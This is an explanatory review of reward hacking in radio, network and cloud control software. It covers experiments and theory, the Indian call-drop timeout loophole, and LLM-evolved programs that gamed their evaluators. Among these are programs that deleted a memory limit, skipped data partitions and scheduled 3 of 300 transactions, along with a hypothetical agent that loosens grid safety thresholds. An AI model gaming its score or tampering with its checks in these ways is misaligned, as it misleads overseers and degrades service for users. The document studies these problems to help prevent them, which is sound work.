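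### Evidence that radio controllers exploit their rewards

The idea that a network controller might game its reward is familiar. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a controller that raises throughput by breaking delay limits as an example of reward hacking, but does not describe an experiment. Chergui (2025), in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, argues that telecom automation suffers from "metric fixation", in which algorithms maximise scores and neglect what is harder to measure, but does not test this claim.

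Experimental evidence is scarce. The clearest published case comes from Ericsson and concerns link adaptation, not energy saving. In link adaptation, a base station decides how much data to pack into each transmission. Too little data wastes capacity, but if there is too much, the phone cannot decode the packet and the base station has to send it again, up to four times in this system.

Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, trained a controller to make this choice. When a packet gets through, the reward is the spectral efficiency achieved. When attempt number n fails, the reward is −α × n, so α (alpha) sets the penalty for failure. They trained three versions that differed only in α (0, 0.5 or 2), using varied simulated networks. They then tested each version in five scenarios against the standard method, which aims for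 10% of transmissions to fail.

With α = 0, the controller learned to overload its transmissions and rely on repeats to get the data through. Demirel and colleagues write that this policy "exploits retransmissions". Spectral efficiency was the highest of the three, about 40% above the standard method in the scenario with fast-moving users. But throughput suffered, because it depends on the total time to deliver each packet, including failed attempts. With α = 2, the controller became too cautious, and both measures fell. Throughput peaked near α = 0.5.

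The α = 0 version fits the definition of specification gaming, since its score rose while the service that users receive got worse. But Demirel and colleagues had foreseen the problem and removed the penalty to study its effect. The result therefore shows that a learned radio controller will exploit this kind of flaw in its reward, but not how often designers who are trying to prevent such flaws miss one. The reward already counted the radio resources used across all attempts, which made repeat attempts less rewarding, but this plausible safeguard was not enough without the explicit penalty. The researchers could see the drop in throughput because they measured it separately from the reward, a practice that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends.

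No comparable experiment appears to exist for controllers that switch off cells. This is weak evidence that they don't exploit their rewards, because few studies are set up to detect such exploitation. Bordin and colleagues, for example, use the same packet-based energy measure to train their controllers and to report the savings. A direct test would be to train a controller on that measure and then score it with a power model that includes the electricity a cell draws while idle. *Demo* (Bordin, Lacava and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of their simulator in which other researchers can train their own controllers, so much of the equipment for this test is available.

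## How an objective can be met without serving its purpose

In the Ericsson experiment, removing one penalty made a controller's score rise while the service got worse. Researchers have also studied more generally when this can happen. They compare a proxy, which the software measures and optimises, with a true objective, which represents everything the operator wants. Nobody can write down the true objective in full, but by assuming it exists, researchers can prove results about the gap between it and the proxy.

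### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if a controller could follow two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect. Switching from π to π′ then improves the score and worsens the result. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the score can never do harm.

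Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy omits the kitchen but is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on that proxy while being worth less to the owner.

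This safety depends on the robot making a definite choice about each room. If it may also act at random, the proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. Cleaning only the attic, on nine nights out of ten, scores an average of 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 0.9 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen, every night, scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a controller can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does or, uselessly, gives every policy the same score. The same holds among policies that score close to the maximum. If the controller must pick from a finite list of policies, at least one unhackable proxy that simplifies or refines the true objective always exists, but the operator may not have chosen it.

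Both cases can occur among radio controllers. PPO, which trained several of the energy-saving controllers, learns a probability for each action, so the stricter result applies to it during training. A controller that picks one of three fixed plans for the night has so few options that an engineer could compare every pair. The proofs also assume that the network has a finite number of states and that the reward depends only on the present state and action. The first assumption is a reasonable approximation for digital measurements. But a reward that uses a rolling average depends on the past, so it meets the second only if the controller's state includes the readings in that average.

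Calling a proxy hackable is a fairly weak criticism, because it means only that a harmful way to raise the score exists, and a search may never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition arguably too strict.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens if the search continues. In their model, people value several things that compete for the same limited resources, but the software's objective includes only some of them. Taking resources from an omitted item does not lower the score, and giving them to an included item raises it. The software therefore keeps moving resources from omitted items to included ones until the omitted items reach their lowest possible level.

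The paper's example is a video recommender, but similar arithmetic applies to a mobile network cell. Suppose it divides 100 units of capacity among four services. The benefit of each service is the square root of its capacity, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The objective includes video calls and web browsing but omits text messages and alarm systems.

| Units for each included service | Units for each omitted service | Score | Total benefit |
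|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 41 | 9 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Moving capacity to calls and browsing helps at first, because they started with too little. Once capacity is evenly split, each further gain in the score takes more benefit from the services the score omits than it adds to calls and browsing. An operator who checked the total benefit after the first change would have seen it rise and had good reason to trust the objective.

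Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can exceed any amount if an omitted item can fall far enough. Most quantities in a network have a floor that prevents this. An alarm system's data rate can't go below zero, so the total benefit in the table stops falling at 14.1. Reserving 9 units for each omitted service would raise that minimum to 18.8. Even a limited loss may be serious, since a data rate of zero leaves people who rely on the alarm without it.

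The model's other assumptions fit networks reasonably well. Services share spectrum, transmit power and computing capacity, and the first megabit per second usually matters more than the fiftieth. A video call is a partial exception, since it is useless below a certain rate. The model also assumes that the software maximises its score, but whether this holds depends on how the operator writes the objective. If the target is a delay of less than 100 milliseconds, taking more capacity doesn't improve the score once the delay is 90, whereas an instruction to minimise energy use sets no level at which the controller can stop.

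*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang add that the problem grows with the number of tools an AI system can use, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair of a controller's settings interacts, their formula gives at least 15 things to check for 5 settings and 55 for 10. If an operator increased the checks from 10 to 20 as the settings went from 5 to 10, coverage would still fall from two-thirds to just over a third. This probably overstates the difficulty for networks, because one measurement can cover many interactions. For example, a count of refused calls includes refusals caused by any combination of settings.

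### Changing which users count

The following four examples use invented numbers to illustrate what loopholes look like in practice, which the theory doesn't show. For each loophole, there is a clause that would close it, but the clause has a drawback.

A cell serves nine users at 20 megabits per second (Mbps) and one user, at the edge of its range, at 1 Mbps. The average is 18.1 Mbps, and the intent requires an average of at least 19 Mbps. If the controller disconnects the slow user, the average over connected users rises to 20 Mbps and the network meets the intent.

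The controller can still meet the target by disconnecting a user even if the average counts everyone who tries to connect and scores a disconnected user as 0. If the other users' speeds stay the same, the average after the disconnection is 18 Mbps, slightly worse than before. But a phone with a weak signal takes up a lot of transmission time. If disconnecting it frees enough time for the others to reach 22 Mbps, the average is 19.8, which meets the target.

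*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a traffic simulation in which controllers rewarded for average speed learned to stop some cars from merging onto a main road. Cars already on the road no longer had to slow down, and they greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, so the average speed rose.

A minimum for each user, say 2 Mbps, closes this version of the loophole. But holding one distant phone at 2 Mbps may slow the other nine by far more than that user gains, and a phone in a basement may make the target impossible to meet. Counting attempts is also difficult, because someone has to decide whether a phone that retries fifty times counts once or fifty times, and a phone with no signal never appears in the records.

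### A baseline that moves

The utilisation intent from Clemm and colleagues allows service to get steadily worse if the software keeps recalculating the historical mean. If the mean covers only the previous period, a controller can raise delay by 19% each period and stay within the 20% allowance. Delay that starts at 50 milliseconds would then rise to 59.5, 70.8, 84.3 and 100.3 milliseconds, doubling in four periods without violating the intent.

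Averaging over a longer window slows the drift but does not stop it. Even if the mean covers the whole history, delay reaches 72.6 milliseconds after four periods.

To stop the drift, the operator can use a fixed baseline, either a particular month or a ceiling of, say, 60 milliseconds. Someone then has to maintain it. If an upgrade cuts delay to 25 milliseconds, the old ceiling lets the controller allow delay to rise above its level before the upgrade. If traffic grows, the same ceiling may become impossible to meet. A baseline that can tighten but never loosen would protect the gains from the upgrade, but one quiet holiday week could tighten it to a level the network can't meet in an ordinary week.

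### Harm concentrated in one place

An energy-saving intent allows up to 5% of a region's 20,000 users to fall below a minimum data rate on any night. The cell serving a village of 1,000 users draws about as much power as a much busier one in town. Switching off the village's cell saves the most energy per person affected, so the controller does it every night, using the whole allowance. If it spread the harm evenly, each user would have about 18 nights a year below the minimum rate. Instead, the villagers have 365 and everyone else has none, but the regional figure is 5% either way.

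A penalty on the share of underserved users, like the one in EARL, cannot distinguish these two patterns. Averaging call-drop rates over a large area can similarly hide a bad cell.

The operator could apply the 5% limit to each cell instead of the region, or cap the number of bad nights per user. Both reduce the savings, since the village's cell may be one of the few worth switching off. Percentages are also unreliable for small groups. In a cell with 20 users at night, one phone behind thick walls accounts for 5%. If the software checks 500 cells every hour, it makes 12,000 checks a day, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 120 false alarms. Even with a per-cell limit, the harm could fall on one street within a cell or on owners of older phones.

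### A cost the objective does not name

Phones save power by switching off their receivers and waking at intervals to check for data. If a phone wakes every 320 milliseconds, an incoming packet waits 160 milliseconds on average. A controller with a delay target of 100 milliseconds can shorten the interval to 80, which cuts the average wait to 40. The phone now wakes four times as often. If these checks used 5% of the battery each day, they now use 20%, and none of the intent's metrics reflect the increase. Similarly, a controller responsible for one cell can improve that cell's figures by moving thirty phones to a neighbouring cell, which then becomes overloaded.

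A frame condition, an explicit statement of what an action must leave unchanged, would close this loophole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a higher score means a better result if the software holds every omitted item constant and the objective values the included ones correctly. They also point out that holding the omitted items constant is hard when there are many of them and some are unknown.

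Even for items on the list, a strict condition can make the intent impossible to meet. Switching off a cell moves its phones to neighbouring cells, so a rule that the neighbours' load must not change forbids the energy saving the operator asked for. The operator has to permit some change, such as 5 percentage points, and the controller may use all of it. Battery drain is also hard to measure, because the network can count how often it makes a phone wake, but this is only a proxy.

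### A closing clause in a simple simulation

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) measures the effect of such a clause. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clear four patches of dirt from a five-by-five grid and put them in a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can also raise its score by covering dirt with a rug. After training on the sensor's count alone, the robot scored 23 out of 24 and delivered nothing to the bin.

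Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end. The retrained robot never used the rug and delivered two of the four patches, again with a sensor score of 23.

Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the figures include one penalised event. The robot covered nothing, so it must have picked up a third patch and still been carrying it when time ran out, which the sensor counted as clean. Osei also used demonstrations of proper cleaning for half of each training batch, because the robot was unlikely to discover the longer route by itself. And Osei knew which behaviours to penalise from having built the loopholes, whereas network operators rarely know this in advance.

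### Why a closed loop makes this worse

A loophole does harm only if the controller finds it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates, with a small example, how search changes that chance. The example is about language model outputs, but the same numbers can describe a controller choosing among three settings.

| Setting | Chance of trying it | True value | Score |
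|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score combines the true value with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in C. A controller that tried one setting at random would rarely pick C, and between A and B the score points the right way. Suppose instead that the controller makes several random tries and keeps the setting with the highest score. The averages work out as follows:

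| Number of tries | Chance of finding C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A few tries help because they make the controller more likely to find A. With a hundred tries, it usually finds C, and the true value drops well below what a single random choice would give. The score keeps rising slightly, so the loop's own measurements don't show this drop. A controller that tries a new setting every 15 minutes makes 96 tries a day.

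Frequent measurement is a poor safeguard if every measurement has the same gap. If a delay figure omits refused calls, reading it a hundred times gives no more information about them than reading it once. An engineer who stumbled on a setting that lowered the figure by refusing calls might notice that phones were failing to connect, but the loop would keep the setting because the figure had improved.

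A stronger search can have the same effect as a longer one. In the traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, smaller models let cars on the ramp merge, which slowed the other vehicles slightly, while larger models blocked the ramp.

Operators can repair an objective after they notice a problem, but the software then optimises the repaired version. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a cycle in which each repair changes what the next round of optimisation exploits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revisions can work in theory, if people update the objective to cover whatever currently matters most and the software wastes no resources. Their proof also requires the software to change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. A loop that acts every 100 milliseconds and reports the next morning could easily break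 that condition. The operator could restore it by limiting how far the settings may move between reviews, though this would slow the loop somewhat.

### When a proxy stays close to its purpose

Optimising an imperfect proxy often does no harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random one, then varied how strongly the software optimised it. The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

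That figure counts any fall, however small, and it depends on how closely the proxies resembled the true reward. The effect was milder in short-sighted agents, which give little weight to later rewards. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, found reward hacking in 21.3% of 2,156 expert-labelled training episodes. Most cases were of low or medium severity, and the researchers had designed some of their environments to provoke reward hacking. Neither percentage is a good estimate for networks.

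A proxy also stays useful when there is a limit on how wrong it can be. Suppose a throughput meter is never off by more than 0.5 Mbps. It might overstate the chosen setting by 0.5 Mbps and understate the best one by 0.5 Mbps, so the setting with the highest reading is at most 1 Mbps slower than the best one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from optimising a measure depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this analysis to cases where the difference is related to the goal, and finds that optimisation stays benign if extreme differences are rare enough.

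An inaccurate meter can satisfy this condition, but a measurement that leaves something out may not. For example, the match-night delay figure could look excellent even if almost nobody could make a call. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

Tight physical limits help by preventing the controller from reaching states that meet the objective without serving its purpose. If the equipment itself guarantees a minimum share of capacity for alarm systems, the controller cannot take it away. A small set of possible actions also helps, because engineers can check each one against a separate measurement. They could do this for the 128 on-off combinations of seven cells. But a controller that chooses one of those combinations for each of ten traffic conditions has about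 10²¹ possible policies, far too many to check one by one.

A limit offers no protection if the controller can change it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most of these outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

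Marklund and colleagues nevertheless accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them. They also prove that a proxy containing very little information about the designer's goals can still improve results if the software optimises it only moderately and stays close to a harmless starting policy. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a suitable degree of optimisation exists but not how to find it. A network operator could apply the result by penalising large departures from settings that engineers already trust, but this would make the loop less likely to discover useful settings that nobody had thought of.

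## Call-drop targets in India: a telecom measure that could be met without better calls

India's rules on dropped calls had a real loophole of the kind that the previous section illustrated with invented numbers. Mobile operators could improve the official call-drop figure without improving anyone's calls. The operators were companies, not automated controllers, but an automated intent might well use the same figure.

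### The 2% benchmark

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) sets minimum standards for phone services. Its mobile benchmarks appeared in *The Standards of Quality of Service of Basic Telephone Service (Wireline)* (2009), regulations that TRAI amended seven times between 2012 and 2019. The original benchmark allowed an operator to drop at most 2% of calls, according to this formula:

drop rate = interrupted calls ÷ established calls × 100

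Operators took the figures from the network's busiest hour and averaged them over a month and a whole licensed service area, typically a state or a very large city. From April 2011, another benchmark allowed no more than 3% of an operator's cells in a service area to have a drop rate above 3%.

The formula counted only established calls, so calls an operator refused did not count against it. TRAI addressed refused calls with a separate benchmark that required at least 95% of call set-up attempts to succeed. It had no similar measure for calls that went silent.

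India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Information Technology investigated call drops in 2016 and 2017. Its *Issues Related to Quality of Services and Reported Call Drops* (2017) describes a dropped call as one that a technical fault cuts off before either person has hung up. If the line goes silent and the caller hangs up, the call does not count as dropped.

### How a longer timeout lowers the drop rate

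A phone that loses its signal during a call often gets it back a moment later, for example after passing a large building. The network therefore waits before ending the call. On 2G (GSM) networks, the length of this wait depends on a setting called the radio link timeout. The phone starts a counter at this value and lowers it each time it fails to decode a signalling message, which the base station sends about twice a second. If the counter reaches zero, the call ends.

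An official from India's telecom department explained the effect to the Standing Committee on Information Technology. Operators normally set the timeout between 32 and 36. A value of 36 holds a silent call for about 18 seconds, while a value of 60 holds it for 30 seconds. In that time the customer says hello a few times, hears nothing and hangs up, so the network records that the customer ended the call.

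Suppose 1,000 callers get through in the busiest hour, and 40 of them lose the signal for at least four seconds. With invented but plausible numbers, the outcomes might be as follows:

| Timeout setting | Longest wait | Signal returns | Caller hangs up first | Network ends the call | Recorded drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 18 seconds | 8 | 7 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 30 seconds | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.0% |

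The longer timeout brings the operator within the 2% benchmark by removing 15 recorded drops, but only two of those callers get to continue their conversations. The other 13 still lose their calls, after a longer silence. Because the longer timeout does save some calls, no one can tell from the drop rate alone whether an operator raised it to save calls or to hide drops.

### The Delhi drive tests and the operators' reply

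In a drive test, a car carries test phones along a route while the phones make calls. A contractor ran one for TRAI in and around Delhi from 3 to 6 May 2016. According to The Hindu, the phones made 12,300 calls over about 600 kilometres, on 14 networks belonging to eight operators. Idea's 3G network dropped 6.2% of its calls, Airtel's 2G network 3.3% and Vodafone's 2G network 2.8%. The newspaper also reported that TRAI had found Aircel using the timeout more than its peers to mask dropped calls.

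If the contractor divided the calls evenly, each network received about 880. A network with a true drop rate of 2% would then usually have a measured rate between about 1% and 3%. Vodafone's result could therefore be due to chance, but Idea's almost certainly was not, at least for that route.

The operators' industry body, the Cellular Operators Association of India (COAI), objected that a 600-kilometre route could not represent a region of 46,208 square kilometres, according to domain-b's *Telcom operators question Trai’s drive test results* (2016). Bhupta's *Telcos contest call-drop test drive, accuse Trai of bad faith* reports that COAI accused TRAI of testing only in problem areas, where operators had trouble finding sites for their equipment. COAI also said that every operator met the 2% benchmark across the Delhi service area as a whole, and that the headlines about masking were misleading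 because TRAI's own results showed only one operator out of line. NDTV noted that COAI did not contest the finding about Aircel.

COAI was right that the test could not give a drop rate for the whole region. That objection is weaker against the finding about the timeout, because a base station broadcasts its timeout setting and a test phone can read it directly. Meeting the benchmark across Delhi does not rebut the charge of masking either, because a long timeout lowers the drop rate that the benchmark uses.

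Airtel and Idea defended their use of the timeout on technical grounds before the Standing Committee on Information Technology. Airtel said that the GSM standard includes the timeout so that calls can survive brief losses of signal, and allows any value from 4 to 64. It said that a low value would cut off calls that might have recovered, and that a high one helps keep calls connected when a disaster knocks out many base stations. Idea said that TRAI had singled out base stations with values above 40, and that more than 95% of Idea's cells were at 40 or below.

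In June 2016 the telecom department's official told the committee that some operators had set the timeout high, and that the department was seeking explanations and would make sure this did not happen again. By contrast, TRAI told the committee that operators had raised the timeout in some areas to manage traffic, which let calls there continue through a short spell of poor quality. TRAI took no action because it had no benchmark for the timeout.

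Some operators are well established to have used long timeouts in some places, and a long timeout can cause a dropped call to be recorded as a customer hanging up. None of these accounts shows why the operators chose those values or how many dropped calls this removed from the figures. TRAI could have estimated the number by changing the timeout in a sample of cells and counting how many callers hung up after a silence. The operators' motive matters for deciding whether to punish them, but not for judging the measure, because an engineer who raised the timeout purely to save calls would have lowered the recorded drop rate by the same amount.

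### Averages that hid bad cells

The 2% benchmark was also an average over a whole service area. Every operator met it in the last quarter of 2016, but some missed a separate limit on the share of cells with drop rates above 3%. There were 16 such cases for 2G and 10 for 3G, where each case is one operator in one service area. In Assam, almost 16% of Aircel's 2G cells had drop rates above 3%, more than five times the permitted share.

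The Standing Committee on Information Technology concluded that averaging quality over a service area did not give a realistic picture, and recommended measuring it by district, or even by base station. The operators had mostly opposed this, arguing that they plan their networks for a whole service area, that some causes of poor service are outside their control, and that a single cell's busiest hour can shift suddenly when people move.

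TRAI came to share the committee's view. In an August 2017 statement quoted by TelecomTalk, it said that averaging hid poorly performing cells, so operators met the benchmarks while "customers were complaining about the poor quality of service". COAI again replied that quality depends partly on things an operator can't control, according to Eastern Mirror. Long timeouts would also have produced good figures and unhappy customers, so the complaints don't prove that averaging was the whole problem.

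### The 2017 remedy

TRAI had asked in August 2016 whether it should regulate the timeout, according to Business Standard's *Telecom regulator issues consultation paper on service quality standards*. TRAI's new rules, which took effect in October 2017, replaced the average drop rate and the limit on bad cells with two percentile measures, both based on each cell's drop rate in its own busiest hour of the day.

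TRAI explains the measures with an example network of 10,000 cells over 90 days. For Network_QSD(90,90), the operator sorts each cell's 90 daily drop rates from lowest to highest and takes the 81st. It then sorts these 10,000 values the same way and takes the 9,000th, which must be no more than 2%. In a network that passes, at least 9,000 cells each had drop rates of no more than 2% on at least 81 days.

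Network_QTD(97,90) starts with the days instead. For each day, the operator sorts the drop rates of all 10,000 cells and takes the 9,700th. It then sorts the 90 daily values and takes the 81st, which must be no more than 3%. So on at least 81 days, at least 9,700 cells must stay within 3%.

Suppose 8,500 cells drop 1% of their calls every day and 1,500 drop 5%. If the cells are equally busy, the average is 1.6%, which met the old benchmark. The new rules use the drop rate of the 9,000th-best cell, which is 5%, so the network fails. It would also have failed the old limit on bad cells, but the new penalties rise with the size of the failure. The maximum is 500,000 rupees for each measure and 1 million rupees a quarter in total (about $16,000 at the time), a small sum for a national operator.

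Because the results are percentiles, as many as 300 of the 10,000 cells could drop half their calls every day without affecting either one. An operator just over the limit also gains more from repairing a cell that drops 2.1% of its calls than one that drops 20%, because the first repair is probably easier and may be enough to pass.

Business Standard reported that TRAI had also set a benchmark for the timeout after the allegations of masking. The regulations give that benchmark as "4 to 64", the full range Airtel had described to the committee, so it ruled out nothing that the GSM standard allowed. The record-keeping rule was stricter. An operator that kept a base station's timeout at 48 (24 seconds) or higher for more than three days in a row had to record the location and a valid reason, and show them to TRAI on request, but a setting of 44 (22 seconds) required no explanation.

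### From percentiles to silent calls

The timeout benchmark covered only GSM networks, while calls were increasingly moving to 4G, which carries speech as data packets. In 2018 TRAI also limited packet loss on these calls to 2% in each direction, averaged over a quarter.

TRAI's *Review of Quality-of-Service Standards for Access Services (Wireless and Wireline)* (2023) acknowledges that the 2017 changes had not resolved customers' problems with dropped and muted calls. It also found that quarterly results for a whole service area still hid poor service in particular districts, and even in whole states where a service area covers more than one. The percentile measures could not prevent this, because the 300 worst cells in the example could all be in the same district.

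In August 2024, TRAI replaced three earlier sets of regulations with one (TRAI, 2024). The reporting rules are in TRAI's *Amendment to Direction issued vide F. No. RG-17/(3)/2022-QoS* (2025). On 2G and 3G networks, at least 88% of cells must now stay within a 2% drop rate on at least 88% of days. On 4G and 5G networks, both figures are 92%. TRAI loosened the test slightly for the older networks and tightened it for the newer ones. Operators must also submit every cell's district and daily drop rate. This probably does more to stop averages from hiding bad cells than any choice of percentile, since TRAI can examine the worst cells itself. The reporting form has no column for the timeout or for silent calls.

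TRAI addressed silent calls in August 2026, ten years after the official described customers saying hello to a dead line. In *Draft Amendments in ‘The Standards of Quality of Service of Access’* (2026), it reports that up to 22% of calls in some drive tests contained a silence. It had never set a limit on silences because it expected the network to drop a call once a silence became noticeable. A long timeout keeps the call connected instead. However, TRAI does not say what caused the silences in the tests, and congestion or a failed transfer between cells could also produce them.

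TRAI proposed a "silence call rate" of at most 1%, starting on 1 October 2026. Operators would count every gap of four seconds or more in the stream of voice packets during the busiest hour, then divide the total by the number of calls established. A call with three such gaps would count three times. At first, TRAI would not fine operators for missing the target, but it said it might reconsider after more drive tests.

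If networks could count gaps this way, the silence rate for the 1,000 calls in the earlier example would be 4% with either timeout, because 40 callers lost the signal for at least four seconds. This measure does not depend on who ends the call. An operator could still use a longer timeout to rescue a few calls, but the other silent calls would no longer disappear from the figures.

### The same settings under an automated intent

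An operator could easily give a controller the intent to keep dropped calls below 2% and let it adjust radio settings, including the timeout. If the controller tries different values and keeps those that lower the drop rate, it will tend to move the timeout towards 64. Operators were automating some of this work by 2017, when the Standing Committee on Information Technology listed self-optimising network technology among their measures against dropped calls. The committee did not report whether that software could change the timeout.

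The operator could forbid the controller to change the timeout, but then the controller couldn't rescue calls where the signal is patchy. The operator could instead detect a lost connection from the signal itself. The energy-saving controllers that Bordin and colleagues trained use such a measure, and a longer timeout would not improve their score.

The Indian case does not show that any automated controller has exploited a timeout. The companies had motives that a controller lacks, such as avoiding fines and the cost of new base stations, and the authorities could ask them to explain themselves. A valid reason for a long timeout must be recorded, which presupposes that someone had one. If a controller learned the setting by trial and error, the only reason on record may be that the drop rate fell.

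## Documented exploits in AI-designed cloud and network algorithms

Engineers use automated search to write whole control programs as well as to choose settings. Because this code is readable, researchers have been able to show how some programs for cloud networks and data centres earned high scores without performing their intended tasks. In these experiments the language model only wrote code for testing, whereas an AI agent operating a live system could game its task directly.

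### How the search works

The search starts with a working program, such as a scheduler, a router or a load balancer. Software puts the program and a description of the problem into a prompt, and a language model writes a new version. An evaluator runs that version on a fixed set of test workloads, usually in a simulator, and scores it. The software stores each version with its score and uses some of the best as starting points for the next round.

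Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known system of this kind, and open-source equivalents include OpenEvolve. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three open-source systems on ten problems from networking, databases and cloud computing. Each run lasted up to 100 rounds, took at most about eight hours and cost no more than $30.

They argue that such problems suit the method because solutions are easy to verify. For example, they consider it straightforward to check whether a load balancer schedules all its tasks or a router forwards every packet. Such checks are easy to write, but someone has to think of them first, and several evaluators in this field lacked a necessary check. It is hard to anticipate which checks a search will need because a program can do almost anything its language allows, whereas a radio controller picks from a list of settings.

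### Exploits in the Berkeley experiments

Some large language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Companies that run these models spread the experts over many GPUs and make extra copies of the heavily used ones. In one of the ten problems, the program was a load balancer that decides how many copies each expert gets and which GPUs hold them.

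The evaluator based half of each program's score on speed and half on balance, which is the average number of tokens (pieces of text) per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU. If four GPUs handle 100, 100, 100 and 300 tokens, the average is 150 and the balance is 0.5. Balance measures only how evenly the GPUs share the work, so four GPUs that handle 5 tokens each get a perfect score of 1. One program achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts it had to serve. Cheng and colleagues then changed the evaluator to require at least one copy of every expert.

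A second problem, Cloudcast, is to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. A program divides the data into partitions and chooses a route for each. Cloud companies charge for data that leaves a region, so a partition that is never sent costs nothing. One program skipped some partitions and cut the cost by 90%.

The third, Prism, places several language models on a shared group of GPUs. The score is higher when the most heavily loaded GPU has fewer requests relative to its free memory. The models on each GPU must fit within its memory limit. One program deleted the variable that held this limit. Any later use of the variable caused an error, but the program caught the error and continued, so the limit no longer had any effect.

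The search also produced exploits outside infrastructure, in a task to improve how a team of AI agents works together. Some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation and scored well without doing the full task.

### Limited edits as a safeguard

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite the whole file rather than only a part marked as open to change.

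Restricting the model's edits to a marked part of the program file helps because the file usually contains more than the algorithm. It may also contain the limits that the algorithm must respect and the code that carries out its decisions, and a model that rewrites the whole file can change all of these. In Prism, the researchers could put the memory limit outside the marked part, where no edit could delete it. In Cloudcast, they wanted the model to improve only the function that finds a route, but a whole-file rewrite also let it change which partitions the program sent.

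Limited edits also keep each new version close to the one before. Cheng and colleagues compare this to the penalties in reinforcement learning that stop a policy from changing too much in one step. The comparison holds only for a single round, because a hundred small edits can add up to a very different program. Limited edits also make it harder to find a program with a new structure. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing code the search doesn't need from the file.

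A small edit to the code that a search is allowed to change can be enough for an exploit. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used the same kind of search to save memory in language models. While a model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token. Their programs decide which tokens to keep when memory allows only a fraction of them, and the score measures how well the model then answers questions. The search could edit only two small functions. One edit removed the few characters of code that cut the ranked list of tokens down to the permitted number. The program then kept every token, so the model answered as well as it would have with no memory limit.

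Poudel and colleagues responded by checking each program's output as well as its code. A program that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats, or the evaluator rejects it. The published rule is looser for programs that keep whole blocks of tokens, because it lets the program's selection step determine how many tokens remain. Unless another part of the evaluator limits that number, a similar loophole may still exist.

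### How an exploit spreads

A search that has found an exploit tends to build on it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs of three search methods on five tasks, including Prism and Cloudcast. In another task, a program orders 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly without interfering with each other.

The search's best program for this task scored about five times as high as programs that the same language model wrote without seeing earlier versions, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02, so nearly all of the search's apparent benefit came from the exploit.

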